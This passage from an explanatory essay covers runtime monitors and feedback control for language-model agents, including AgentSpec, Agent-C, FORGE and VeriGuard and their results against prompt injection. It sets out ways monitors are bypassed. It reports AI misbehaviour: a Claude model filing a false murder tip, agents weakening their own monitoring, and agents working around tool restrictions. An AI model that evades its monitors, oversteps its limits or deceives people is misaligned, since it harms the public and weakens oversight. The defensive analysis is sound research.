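Anderson showed how a real system failed all three. Under GCOS III, an operating system for a large Honeywell computer, the hardware kept each program inside its own area of memory. That check stopped whenever the operating system did input or output on the program's behalf, so it did not cover every access. The operating system as a whole would not qualify as the monitor either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and test teams had broken into it several times.

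Even on machines like this, Anderson thought a secure query system was possible if users could only submit queries and not write programs. The same distinction applies to language-model agents. An agent with a shell is like a user who can write programs. An agent with only a lookup tool and a refund tool is like a user who can only submit queries, and a small monitor can cover everything it does.

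The design also assumes that somebody has identified the users correctly. A thief with a stolen password gets the owner's permissions, and an agent that obeys instructions hidden in a web page likewise acts with its user's permissions.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting

A table of permissions has no memory, so it cannot express the rule that an agent must confirm a customer's identity before issuing a refund. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), defined exactly which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and halting it before a forbidden one. He represented these policies as automata, simple machines that move between a list of states as events occur. The refund rule needs two states:

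$$\text{unconfirmed}\ \xrightarrow{\ \text{identity check succeeds}\ }\ \text{confirmed}$$

| State | Identity check succeeds | Refund | Any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconfirmed | Move to confirmed | Halt | Stay |
| Confirmed | Stay | Allow and stay | Stay |

Here are two conversations that start in the unconfirmed state:

| Step | First conversation | State | Second conversation | State |
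|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent looks up the returns policy | Unconfirmed | Agent looks up the returns policy | Unconfirmed |
| 2 | Agent checks an email address and finds the customer | Confirmed | Agent checks an email address and finds nobody | Unconfirmed |
| 3 | Agent issues a refund | Confirmed | Agent tries to issue a refund | Halted |

Both agents called the identity tool, but only the first agent's check succeeded. The automaton has to react to the tool's result, because an agent could satisfy a rule that only required the call even if the check failed.

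A halting monitor can enforce a rule *P* only if every run σ that breaks the rule has a point of no return:

$$\neg P(\sigma)\ \Rightarrow\ \exists i\ \forall\tau:\ \neg P(\sigma_{\le i}\,\tau)$$

After the first *i* steps of such a run, no continuation τ can make it satisfy the rule. Computer scientists call a rule of this kind a safety property. Refunding a customer before confirming their identity breaks the rule permanently, because confirming it afterwards does not change the order of events.

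While the agent is running, a monitor can never tell that the rule "every accepted return must lead to a refund" has been broken, because the refund could always come next. Halting the agent would only guarantee that the refund never comes. A monitor that can only halt the agent can therefore prevent a forbidden event, but it cannot make a required one happen.

Rewording an obligation as a prohibition can preserve part of it. "The agent may not close the conversation before issuing the refund" is a safety property, although the agent could obey it without ever issuing the refund by leaving the conversation open. Adding a deadline also gives a definite moment at which the rule is broken. But Basin et al. (2012), who refined Schneider's result, distinguish events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time, so a monitor cannot stop a deadline from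 passing.

Schneider's condition also excludes rules that compare several possible runs, such as a requirement that the agent's emails reveal nothing about a secret file. One cannot tell from a single email whether its wording would have been different if the file had been different. Engineers usually enforce a stricter rule that they can check on one run, such as forbidding outside email after the agent has read the file.

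### What present monitors take into account

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for rules about an agent's next action. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the enforcement is to ask the user. A transfer to the user's son Bob goes ahead, while one to a new employee called Bob waits for approval. Other enforcements stop the agent, run a fixed action, or tell the model to reconsider. The rules have the same if-then form as MYCIN's, and Python functions evaluate the checks.

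The two-state automaton above has a gap. Once it reaches the confirmed state, it allows a refund on anybody's order. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, close gaps of this kind with a system called Agent-C, which stores the arguments and results of every call and can also query the shop's database. Its rule for opening an order requires an earlier identity check that succeeded and returned the customer who owns that order. Before a call runs, a solver tests whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules:

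$$\text{allow } c\ \iff\ \exists\tau:\ \Psi(h\,c\,\tau)$$

Here *h* is the history, *c* is the proposed call and Ψ is the set of rules. Agent-C uses Schneider's condition as a test, blocking a call exactly when nothing the agent did afterwards could satisfy the rules.

Agent-C runs the test while the model is still producing the call. If the model's weights are available, Agent-C goes back to an earlier token and chooses another, which can turn a forbidden order lookup into an identity check. Commercial providers do not expose all the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C rejects the whole call and asks again. It records an error after a limited number of failed attempts. Rules can also require a later call. The agent cannot finish normally without making that call, but it can still finish with an error, as we would expect from Schneider's result.

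For some rules, the order of calls matters less than where the data came from. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an outside supplier's document and email the summary. The document contains an instruction to send internal data to an attacker. The agent reads a confidential file and then tries to email an outside address. Each of these steps could be legitimate on its own. FORGE, the system that Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe, records which earlier events could have influenced each new one. Its rules are in Datalog, a logic language that comes from database research, and two of them amount to this:

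$$\begin{aligned}
\text{DependsOn}(a,b)\land\text{Tainted}(b)&\Rightarrow\text{Tainted}(a)\\
\text{ExternalSend}(a)\land\text{Tainted}(a)\land\text{HasSecret}(a)&\Rightarrow\text{Deny}(a)
\end{aligned}$$

The first rule passes the label "tainted" from untrusted text to everything that depends on it, and a similar rule does the same for secrets. The second rule blocks the email because it carries both labels. Nobody can see which parts of the context a model used, so FORGE assumes that each output depends on all of them. This is safe, but one untrusted document then taints everything the agent does while the document remains in its context.

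The code that makes these decisions can itself contain mistakes. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model write the policy as a Python function *p*, together with conditions that must hold before and after it runs. The system asks the user about ambiguities, tests the function, and then has a program verifier prove

$$\{C_{\text{pre}}\}\ p\ \{C_{\text{post}}\}$$

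This means that if the first conditions hold when *p* starts, the second conditions will hold when it ends. All this happens before the agent runs. During the run, the finished function only has to approve or reject each action.

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification is meant to save developers from rewriting the same policy for every agent framework. It defines eight points at which a harness consults the policy, including before and after each model call and each tool call. The policy returns a decision to allow, warn, deny or escalate, and the specification also covers what happens when the check itself fails. Microsoft argues that ordinary access control is too coarse, because permission to post in Slack is harmless until the agent has read a confidential document. But each check is independent and uses only the history that the harness passes in. A refund rule that depends on an identity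 check can't be applied if the harness leaves out the result of that check. Microsoft's announcement reports no measurements.

Only some of these developers mention the older work. Palumbo and colleagues cite both Anderson and Schneider and call their component a reference monitor. Wang and colleagues cite 2011 research on runtime enforcement in ordinary software, and Kamath and colleagues cite monitors based on temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events. Neither the VeriGuard paper nor Microsoft's announcement cites Anderson or Schneider, although both describe a component that checks actions before they run.

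### Obedience with and without enforcement

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. The test has 165 ordinary tasks and 34 in which the customer tries to make the agent break a rule. With the policy only in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 77.4% of tasks and GPT-5 in 83.7%. With Agent-C, both models followed the rules in 100% of tasks.

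The rates behind the average varied widely. Without enforcement, both models followed the rules more than 90% of the time on ordinary shop tasks and about 70% of the time on ordinary airline tasks. When customers at the shop were hostile, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in only 4 of 17 tasks. One customer wanted a refund paid to a PayPal account instead of the credit card used for the purchase, and the model tried to do this even though the prompt forbade it.

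The 100% follows from the design, because a call that breaks a formal rule never runs. The share of tasks the agent could still complete is more informative. In the original paper, it rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The conference version of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* has lower figures, from 66.1% to 69.3% and from 61.0% to 64.3% respectively. These match the average over the 165 ordinary tasks, so they are probably the better ones.

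This test counts a task as completed only if the agent also followed the rules, so some of the gain may come from runs that would otherwise have lost credit for a violation. Preventing a violation often did not lead to success. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 30% of ordinary airline tasks, but enforcement raised the share it completed by only 1.5 percentage points.

Smaller open models followed the rules much less often, with three versions of Qwen3 averaging 37.8%. DynaGuard, a language model that checks each action against the written policy, raised this to 73.8%, and AgentSpec raised it to 82.3%. Agent-C's developers wrote the AgentSpec rules for this comparison, and AgentSpec's own developers might have written rules that covered more of the policy. For the largest of the three models, Agent-C increased the average running time by 44%.

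AgentSpec's developers tested it in three other domains, the first of which was code. They gave an agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run a program for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of those programs. In two of the 25 categories, the agent's programs did not contain the fault they were supposed to have. Without those categories, the rules caught 333 of 364 programs, or about 91%, which agrees with the paper's claim of over 90%. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 harmless and let them run. The test contained no ordinary programming tasks, so it does not measure how often the rules would interrupt normal work.

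The second domain was household robots. Without rules, the robot agent carried out between 0% and 79% of hazardous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop, depending on the type of hazard. With rules, it carried out none. In the driving test, AgentSpec enforced traffic rules in eight scenarios where a self-driving system had previously broken the law or become stuck, and the system complied in all eight. Eight scenarios are too few to show how well the rules would work in ordinary traffic.

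Where researchers measured both sides, enforcement sometimes increased the amount of legitimate work completed and sometimes reduced it sharply:

| System and test | Violations or successful attacks, without and with | Legitimate tasks completed, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot | 0–79% by hazard, then 0% | 58.6%, then 54.3% |
| Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.6%, then 0% | 66.1%, then 69.3% |
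| Agent-C, GPT-5 | 16.3%, then 0% | 61.0%, then 64.3% |
| FORGE, airline service | No rate given | 74.7%, then 81.5% |
| FORGE, shop service | No rate given | 86.3%, then 87.4% |
| FORGE, AgentDojo, rules for each action | 14.1%, then 0.9% | 83.7%, then 62.5% |
| FORGE, AgentDojo, strict information-flow rules | 14.1%, then 0.6% | 83.7%, then 33.2% |

The customer-service rows are averages over three recent models. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did slightly worse with enforcement. The gains came mainly from tasks where FORGE had blocked something. In customer service, a rule usually describes part of doing the job properly, so an agent that learns why the harness blocked its call can often correct its mistake and finish the task.

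Enforcing rules is harder in AgentDojo because the rules must separate what the user wanted from what an attacker wanted. The strict policy forbids any consequential action once untrusted text is in the context, which rules out much of what people ask assistants to do. The other policy checks each action separately, including whether the user asked for its effect and where the recipient's address came from. The agent completed nearly twice as much work under this policy as under the strict one, but still lost about a quarter of the tasks it would otherwise have finished. A simpler defence, in which a language model chose which tools to permit based on the user's request, let 3.1% of attacks succeed and kept 73.4% of tasks. It might be the better choice for an agent whose mistakes are easy to undo.

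### After the monitor blocks an action

Schneider's monitor halts the program, but a harness has other options. Miculicich and colleagues compared several with the same VeriGuard policies and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using tasks in which an attacker interfered with the agent:

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
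| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Explain, and also block the tool call | 0% | 63.3% |

Ending the task gives the same protection as blocking one tool call, but nobody would use an assistant that abandons its work whenever it meets an attack. An explanation alone is just more text in the context, and the model sometimes carried on anyway. Combining a block with an explanation works because code prevents the action and the explanation helps the model find another way.

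Without any defence, 51.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 42.1% of tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 also completed more tasks with VeriGuard than without a defence. Only Claude Sonnet 4 completed fewer attacked tasks with VeriGuard (85.1%) than without a defence (89.0%), while the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 49.9% to zero.

The formal proof may have contributed little to these results. A language model that judged each action against the same policy also stopped every attack, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash only 40.2% of tasks succeeded, compared with 63.3% for VeriGuard. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's stages one at a time, successful attacks seem to have reached zero before the proof stage. However, a proof covers inputs that no test tried, which matters against an attacker who adapts. Anderson similarly argued that if a test team fails to break into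 a system, the system's security is still unknown.

### How enforcement fails

A rule can test an action's name, arguments and history, but not its purpose. One of AgentSpec's rules flags programs that unpack stored Python objects, because objects from an attacker can run hidden code. All 24 programs it flagged were harmless, since they only unpacked data they had defined themselves. Wrong actions that a rule allows are harder to notice than false alarms. If a user has two relatives called Bob, the transfer rule lets the agent pay the wrong one. NOMOS's repaired Slack rule failed for the same reason, because it could not distinguish an address the user needed from an attacker's address.

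More detailed rules can capture some purposes. For example, a rule that forbids pouring except onto a list of suitable objects lets the robot water a plant. But somebody has to anticipate each case. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote a rule from a vague instruction about liquids, the rule banned pouring altogether.

The second kind of failure is an action that bypasses the monitor. Wang and colleagues suggest detecting file deletion by searching the agent's code for a command such as `os.system("rm")`, but this search would miss a program that deletes the same file with `os.remove`. FORGE covers more routes because it intercepts both tool calls and requests from common web libraries, but Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that a program could avoid its checks by opening a lower-level network connection. In the AgentDojo test, the few attacks that still had an effect worked through the agent's final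 written answer, which FORGE did not monitor in that test. Enforcing limits in the operating system, as Codex's sandbox does, is therefore safer for an agent with a shell, because every way of deleting a file has to go through the operating system.

A monitor also depends on receiving correct facts. VeriGuard's proven function needs arguments, such as the user's role or the recipient's address, and a language model extracts them from the agent's data. *QUADSENTINEL* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses exact logic to decide whether a set of facts breaks a rule, but a language model decides whether a fact such as "this message contains sensitive information" is true. An attacker who can write text that these models read could influence the verdict without changing the rules. A monitor that relies on a language model does not meet Anderson's third condition, because nobody can analyse and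 test such a model completely. The identity check for refunds avoids this problem because it reads a customer number from a database.

The remaining condition is that the agent cannot alter the monitor. According to ABC News (October 2026), OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring. An agent could do this without being hostile. For example, a coding agent asked to make a test suite run faster might turn off the monitor as part of that task if it is allowed to edit the monitor's settings.

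Many current monitors are less isolated from the agent than Anderson wanted. AgentSpec intercepts a function inside LangChain, the library that runs the agent, so an agent with permission to edit that library's files could remove the check. FORGE runs its policy engine as a separate service that verifies identities itself, but the code that sends actions to the service is still in the agent's program. FORGE's guarantee excludes policies that let the agent modify the service or that code. Anyone deploying such a system therefore has to keep the monitor's code, rules and credentials under an account that the agent cannot use.

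### Working out which actions the agent still owes

Blocking cannot produce a required action, but a program can work out which actions are missing. Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, built such a program for a voice assistant in a simulated car. One rule says that when the assistant turns on the air conditioning, it must also close every window that is more than 20% open. A language model translates the policy into executable rules once. Ordinary code then checks each draft response before it takes effect and calculates

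$$\text{owed}=\text{required}(\hat{s})\setminus(\text{done}\cup\text{proposed})$$

Here *ŝ* is the state the car would be in after the drafted actions. The code lists every action the rules require in that state, then removes those the agent has already taken or drafted.

Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the front passenger's is 100% open, and the rear windows are at 0% and 10%. The model's plan is only to turn on the air conditioning. The code reports that two required calls are missing, one to close the driver's window and one to close the front passenger's, and supplies the arguments for both. When the model adds them, the predicted state has both windows closed and no required calls are missing. If the plan had also opened all the windows to 50%, the code would have required the model to close all four, including the rear two, which were fully or nearly closed when it made the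 plan.

The assistant, which used Claude Opus 4.8, attempted each of a competition's 30 hidden tasks three times. It succeeded at least once on 80.0% of tasks, compared with 66.7% for the organisers' baseline agent, and all three times on 53.3%, compared with 50.0%, a difference of one task. It used 362,000 tokens per attempt, compared with the baseline's 82,000, and took 19.2 seconds per turn, compared with 3.2, which is slow for an in-car assistant. The system also included 25 other checks and a language-model critic, so we can't tell from these results how much the owed actions contributed.

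It did best on tasks that tested whether the agent invented information or abilities, where code can look up whether an identifier has appeared before. It did worst when a request was ambiguous. Code could check that the agent asked a question and that the user said yes, but not whether the agent should have asked.

A correct list of required actions does not guarantee that they happen. The model still has to add them to its draft, and the system releases the draft after a limited number of revisions, even if it is incomplete. The harness could make the missing calls itself, much as AgentSpec's driving rules increase the distance to a vehicle ahead. Later theorists confirmed that monitors able to insert actions can enforce more than Schneider's halting monitors can. But a monitor that acts can do harm, for example by closing a window on someone's hand. A window motor can also jam after a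 correct call, so the harness has to read the window's position again to check whether the agent has met its obligation.

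## Correcting the agent by feedback

A harness uses negative feedback when it rereads the window's position after a call to close it and repeats the call if the window is still open. It does not need to detect whether the motor jammed or a passenger pressed the switch. Enforcement works only if somebody has written a rule for the action. Feedback can also correct errors nobody foresaw, but only after they happen, and only if something measures them.

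### Correction and delay

Suppose a thermostat keeps a laboratory water bath at 40 degrees, and a cold flask lowers the temperature by 10. Once a minute, the thermostat reads the temperature and corrects it by *k* times the error *e*, the number of degrees by which the bath is too cold:

$$e_{t+1}=e_t-k\,e_t=(1-k)\,e_t$$

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − *k*, so the error shrinks toward zero if *k* is between 0 and 2. At *k* = 1 it disappears in one step. Between 1 and 2 the bath overshoots, but each swing is smaller than the last.

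If the thermometer is slow, each correction uses the error from one minute earlier:

$$e_{t+1}=e_t-k\,e_{t-1}$$

Trying solutions of the form $e_t=z^t$ gives $z^2-z+k=0$. The two roots multiply to *k*, so when *k* is 1 or more, at least one root has a size of 1 or more and the error does not die out. Both roots are smaller than 1 only when *k* is between 0 and 1. A thermostat with *k* = 1.5 therefore settles with a fast thermometer and runs out of control with a slow one:

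| Minute | Error with a current reading | Error with a reading one minute old |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −5 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −5 |
| 3 | −1.25 | −20 |
| 4 | 0.63 | −12.5 |
| 5 | −0.31 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 36.25 |

Between minutes 2 and 3, the slow thermostat adds 15 degrees of heat to a bath that is already 5 degrees too hot, because it is still reacting to the low temperature it measured at minute 1. Every later correction is also out of date, and the swings keep growing.

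Longer delays leave even less room. If the reading is *d* steps old, the error dies out only for

$$0<k<2\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2(2d+1)}\right)$$

This gives 2 for no delay, 1 for a delay of one step, and about 0.15 for a delay of ten. Anyone who cannot shorten the delay has to make smaller corrections, so the error lasts longer.

### A false police tip

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was running in an automated test where it invented and carried out tasks on randomly selected web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after it was submitted, and told the police on October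 7, after 81 days. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

The tip did little harm because the police website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic had no part in that, and its feedback 72 days later could not have recalled the tip or stopped the model from sending more in the meantime.

A delay this long also makes the correction harder to get right. If a developer adjusted a model once a week using evidence ten weeks old, the formula would limit each adjustment to about 15% of the error. That figure is only illustrative, because false tips are not measured in degrees and training affects a model in more complicated ways than heat affects water, but overcorrection is a real danger. The model, its instructions and the test may all have changed since July, and training a model hard against sending forms may make it refuse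 to send a form its user needs.

Anthropic is modifying its training to make such behaviour less likely, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that, as a much blunter measure, the company also turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring "reliably" catches such behaviour. Restricting access first is sensible when the sensor, here the monitoring, is slow, because it limits what can go wrong before the next reading.

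The other remedy is a faster sensor. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a model that sorts actions into categories, which checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so the delay is close to zero for actions it recognises. It would probably have let the tip through, because using a form on a page that the agent has permission to visit is neither an escape nor unexpected access.

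### How many responses a regulator needs

A fast thermostat can still fail if it has too few responses. Suppose eight flasks each cool the bath by 1 to 8 degrees, and the heater can add either nothing or 4 degrees.

| Flask cools the bath by | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error with the heater off | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Error with the heater on | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

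Leaving the heater off for the first four flasks and turning it on for the other four results in four possible temperatures, 1 to 4 degrees too cold. No policy can produce fewer, because with two responses to eight disturbances, at least one response has to serve four or more disturbances, each of which leads to a different temperature.

This is Ashby's law of requisite variety. It assumes that for any one response, different disturbances give different outcomes. Then

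$$\text{outcomes}\ \ge\ \frac{\text{disturbances}}{\text{responses}}\qquad\text{or, in bits,}\qquad V_O\ \ge\ V_D-V_R$$

In the example, 8 divided by 2 is 4, or, in bits, 3 minus 1 is 2. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, calls the law a very simple theorem with profound consequences. The law is about the number of possible outcomes, not how good they are. Someone who wanted the bath close to 40 degrees would also turn the heater on for the fourth flask, because that brings the bath to exactly 40, even though it adds a fifth possible temperature.

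The instructions for Claude's web test are an informal example of the law. They banned logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but not forms in general. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other actions that nobody had planned for, such as using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching pages. Anthropic calls most of these cases persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not finish a task as given. An agent like this produces new disturbances, and a list of prohibitions has to be extended to cover them.

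However, the law's assumption does not always hold. A lid that keeps every flask out of the bath is a single response that gives the same outcome for all eight disturbances. Cutting off internet access works the same way, as does a monitor that blocks every outgoing message. A small harness can therefore control an agent whose behavior is far more varied than its own, if one of its responses works whatever the agent tries. But a lid also keeps out the flasks somebody wanted to warm. To let useful flasks or messages through, the controller has to tell them apart from the rest, and then the law applies again.

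*Application of Cybernetics and Control Theory for a New Paradigm in Cybersecurity* (Adams, Hitefield and colleagues, 2013) points out that Ashby derived the law for a perfect regulator, which nobody can build. A perfect regulator would keep a bath's temperature from ever changing by acting as soon as it detected someone approaching with a cold flask, whereas an ordinary thermostat acts only after the bath has cooled. The paper also cites Ashby's result that a regulator cannot remove more variety than it can receive information about. A monitor with hundreds of possible responses is therefore no better than one with two if its only information is whether a task succeeded. The same limit applies to a person who oversees many agents.

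### Replacing a controller that fails

Feedback with a fixed *k* cannot recover if the correction has the wrong sign, as in Ashby's example of an autopilot with reversed ailerons. His homeostat could recover because it had two feedback loops. The currents between its units formed a fast loop, and the switches that changed the wiring formed a slow one, which acted only when a vane swung too far. Ashby called a system with this second loop ultrastable. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he proposed that animals adapt similarly. An animal has essential variables, such as body temperature, that must stay within limits for it to survive, and it keeps changing its behaviour until they do.

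The search can take a long time. If 20 two-way switches all have to be right at once, random trials need about a million attempts on average. If each switch can be tested separately and left alone once it is right, the average falls to 40. Ashby made this comparison to argue that a large adaptive system needs parts that can settle independently. The search is also not guaranteed to end. Ashby held that every isolated system with fixed laws of motion moves towards an equilibrium, but Shalizi objects that some chaotic systems pass through nearly all their possible states without settling.

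Coding agents have a version of both loops. The agent edits the code, reads the error messages and edits again. If this fails several times, a harness can discard the attempt and start again with another approach. This works well because software can be copied and restored, so failed trials do little damage, and because separate tests let the agent fix one part at a time. An agent that sends payments can't restore the earlier state after a mistake, so failed trials can do more damage, and it has no separate tests that let it fix one part at a time.

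Wang and colleagues propose using ultrastability to counter goal drift. In their design, the fast loop keeps the agent near its goal by repeating the task in the context, maintaining an explicit record of goals and having the agent replan when it strays. If the agent keeps straying, the slow loop revises the goal itself, for example by reformulating it or asking a person to clarify it.

The homeostat's slow loop changed its wiring but not the limits on its vanes. An agent that can reformulate its own goal is able to change the equivalent of those limits, so it may end a long series of failures by choosing an easier goal. Similarly, a thermostat that responded to a persistent cold spell by lowering its target to 30 degrees would soon register no error, although the room would still be cold. Asking a person avoids this problem, but where the agent can reformulate its goal, the limits should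 be stored where it cannot change them.

### Whether a good regulator contains a model

The homeostat searched blindly. A controller that could predict the effect of each response would not need to, and in 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a theorem that seemed to show that every good controller needs this knowledge. People often quote the paper's title, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, as proof that any successful agent must have an internal picture of its world.

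In the theorem, *S* is the state of the system, *R* the regulator's response and *Z* the outcome that follows from both. A regulator is good if it makes the entropy of *Z*, a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is, as low as possible. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest good regulator always gives the same response to the same state:

$$R=h(S)$$

The proof first shows that the best possible regulator produces only one outcome for each state. If a regulator's responses to one state sometimes led to outcome A and sometimes to outcome B, always choosing whichever outcome is more common overall would make *Z* more predictable. The second step is that when several responses lead to the same outcome, always using the same one is simpler.

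"Model" in the title means only this function *h*. The heater that stays off for flasks 1 to 4 and comes on for flasks 5 to 8 is a good regulator by this definition, so it counts as a model of the flasks, though it contains nothing most people would call a model. John Wentworth made this objection in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), and also noted that the theorem assumes the regulator directly knows the system's state. A regulator that must infer the state from incomplete evidence, as most real ones do, needs a different proof. The definition of "good" is also odd because it is based on how predictable the outcomes are, so a bath that is always exactly 4 degrees too cold counts as well regulated.

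Richens and colleagues proved a result closer to the slogan in *General agents need world models* (2025). Their theorem applies to an agent that can achieve many different multi-step goals in a fully observable environment with a finite number of states. They show how to use the agent's choices alone to recover the probabilities that govern the environment.

Suppose pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time. A tester offers an agent two goals for a series of 100 presses: the door opens at most *k* times, or it opens more than *k* times. The agent's first move commits it to one of them. An agent that is good at reaching goals picks "more than *k*" when *k* is small and switches to "at most *k*" when *k* reaches about 70, so the tester can infer the probability. The estimate becomes more accurate as the agent fails less often and handles longer goals. Richens and colleagues prove that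 if an agent only pursues goals one step ahead, its choices need not reveal the probabilities at all.

Conant and Ashby's theorem shows that a regulator's responses depend consistently on the state, while Richens and colleagues' theorem shows that a capable agent's choices contain a usable description of how its environment works. Neither theorem gives the people in charge a model of the agent itself. They would need one to calculate a safe strength of correction, as an engineer does for a thermostat, but they don't have one for language models.

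### Applying control theory to language models

Researchers have tried to build part of such a model by treating the prompt as a control signal. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, started with a passage of text and asked which outputs a short prompt placed before it could produce. They call an output reachable if some prompt leads to it, and they describe a model as *k*-ε controllable on a set of examples if prompts of at most *k* tokens fail to reach the desired output in no more than a share ε of cases:

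$$\Pr\{\,y\notin R^k(x_0)\,\}\le\varepsilon$$

Here *x*₀ is the passage, *y* the desired output and *R*ᵏ the set of outputs that prompts of up to *k* tokens can reach.

The team tested three models that are small by current standards, two with 7 billion parameters and one with 40 billion, on passages from Wikipedia. In over 97% of cases, a search program found a prompt of up to ten tokens that made the model produce the word that actually came next in the passage. When the target was one of the 75 tokens that originally had the highest probability, the search succeeded at least 85% of the time. In some cases, a prompt of four tokens or fewer turned one of the least likely continuations into the most likely.

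These results concern single tokens, and the prompts came from a search with access to the model's parameters, so the results do not show that a sensible instruction will have the effect its author wants. They also involve no feedback, because the whole prompt is fixed before the model responds. For defenders, they show most clearly that an output that is unlikely in ordinary use may still be reachable with the right prompt, and that anyone who can add text to an agent's context has access to the control signal. The same search method had already been used to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its restrictions.

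Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on how much inputs can control the output of a self-attention head, the component through which a language model combines information from different tokens. The limit depends on the head's parameters and can rule out some outputs. But a language model contains many such heads with other operations between them, so the proof does not extend to the whole model.

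Later work moved from the prompt to the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer on the way to the next token. *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees* (2024), by Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso, fits a simple probe that scores activations for an unwanted quality such as toxicity. If the score for an activation *x* exceeds a limit *c*, the controller makes the smallest change that brings it back. For a probe with weights *w*, in its simplest form, this is

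$$x'=x-\frac{w\cdot x-c}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

After the correction, the probe's score is exactly *c*. This is feedback control because it has a measured quantity, a limit and a correction that depends on the size of the error. The guarantee covers only the probe's score, so text that a reader finds toxic will pass unchanged if its score is within the limit.

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) finds that several popular ways of steering a model amount to proportional control, which is what the thermostat above does. The main weakness of proportional control is that a steady disturbance leaves a steady error. If the bath loses 3 degrees a minute through its walls and *k* is 0.5, the temperature settles 6 degrees too low, where each correction only cancels the loss. The usual remedy is to add a term that accumulates past errors and another that responds to how fast the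 error is changing. The paper adds both to activation steering. Its loop runs from one layer of the network to the next while the model computes a single token, so it does not correct an agent that has been going in the wrong direction for an hour.

*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work. It covers methods that change the prompt, edit the parameters or adjust the activations, and a more ambitious line of research that analyses language models directly as dynamical systems. In training from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning adjusts the first model to raise the predicted score. The survey describes this as a control loop in which the first model is the controlled system, the preferences are the signal and reinforcement learning is the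 controller.

The comparison is helpful but misses a difference that matters for safety. A thermostat stops heating at 40 degrees, whereas training for a higher score has no target at which to stop. Developers do usually penalise the model for moving too far from where it started. Such training is feedback in the everyday sense, but it lacks the margin of error central to Wiener and his colleagues' definition.

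Wang and colleagues' proposal for "agent cybernetics" has a similar weakness. It turns six laws of classical cybernetics into six principles for designing agents. Under their version of requisite variety, an agent needs at least as many distinguishable responses and internal states as its environment has states. Ashby's theorem follows from a table whose rows we can count and whose assumption about outcomes we can check, but nobody can count the states of a software company's systems, and most differences between those states don't matter for a given task. The principle is an analogy with the theorem, whose proof does not apply to it.

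Some of their practical advice is sound even without Ashby's theory. They warn about "feedback blindness", in which a model repeats its earlier plan without taking account of a tool's result, and suggest making it acknowledge each result before it plans the next action. They also recommend checking for agents that repeat the same action over many steps. Ordinary code can do this by comparing tool calls.

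### Keeping a quantity within a range

*BioBlue* (Roland Pihlakas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model can itself act as a thermostat. The models were given simple tasks over many rounds, with the current amounts reported in text. In some tasks, the model had to keep a quantity near a target, where too much was as bad as too little. In others, it had to keep two quantities near their targets, harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it, or balance two goals with diminishing returns.

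The models often did well at first, so they seem to have understood the task. In some runs they then began to increase one quantity without limit, ignoring its target or neglecting the other goal. This happened mainly when there were several objectives. Once a model started doing this, it usually did not recover, although other runs of the same task went well to the end.

A score with a target makes the error explicit. With two quantities *x* and *y* and targets *x*\* and *y*\*, a simple one is

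$$-(x-x^*)^2-(y-y^*)^2$$

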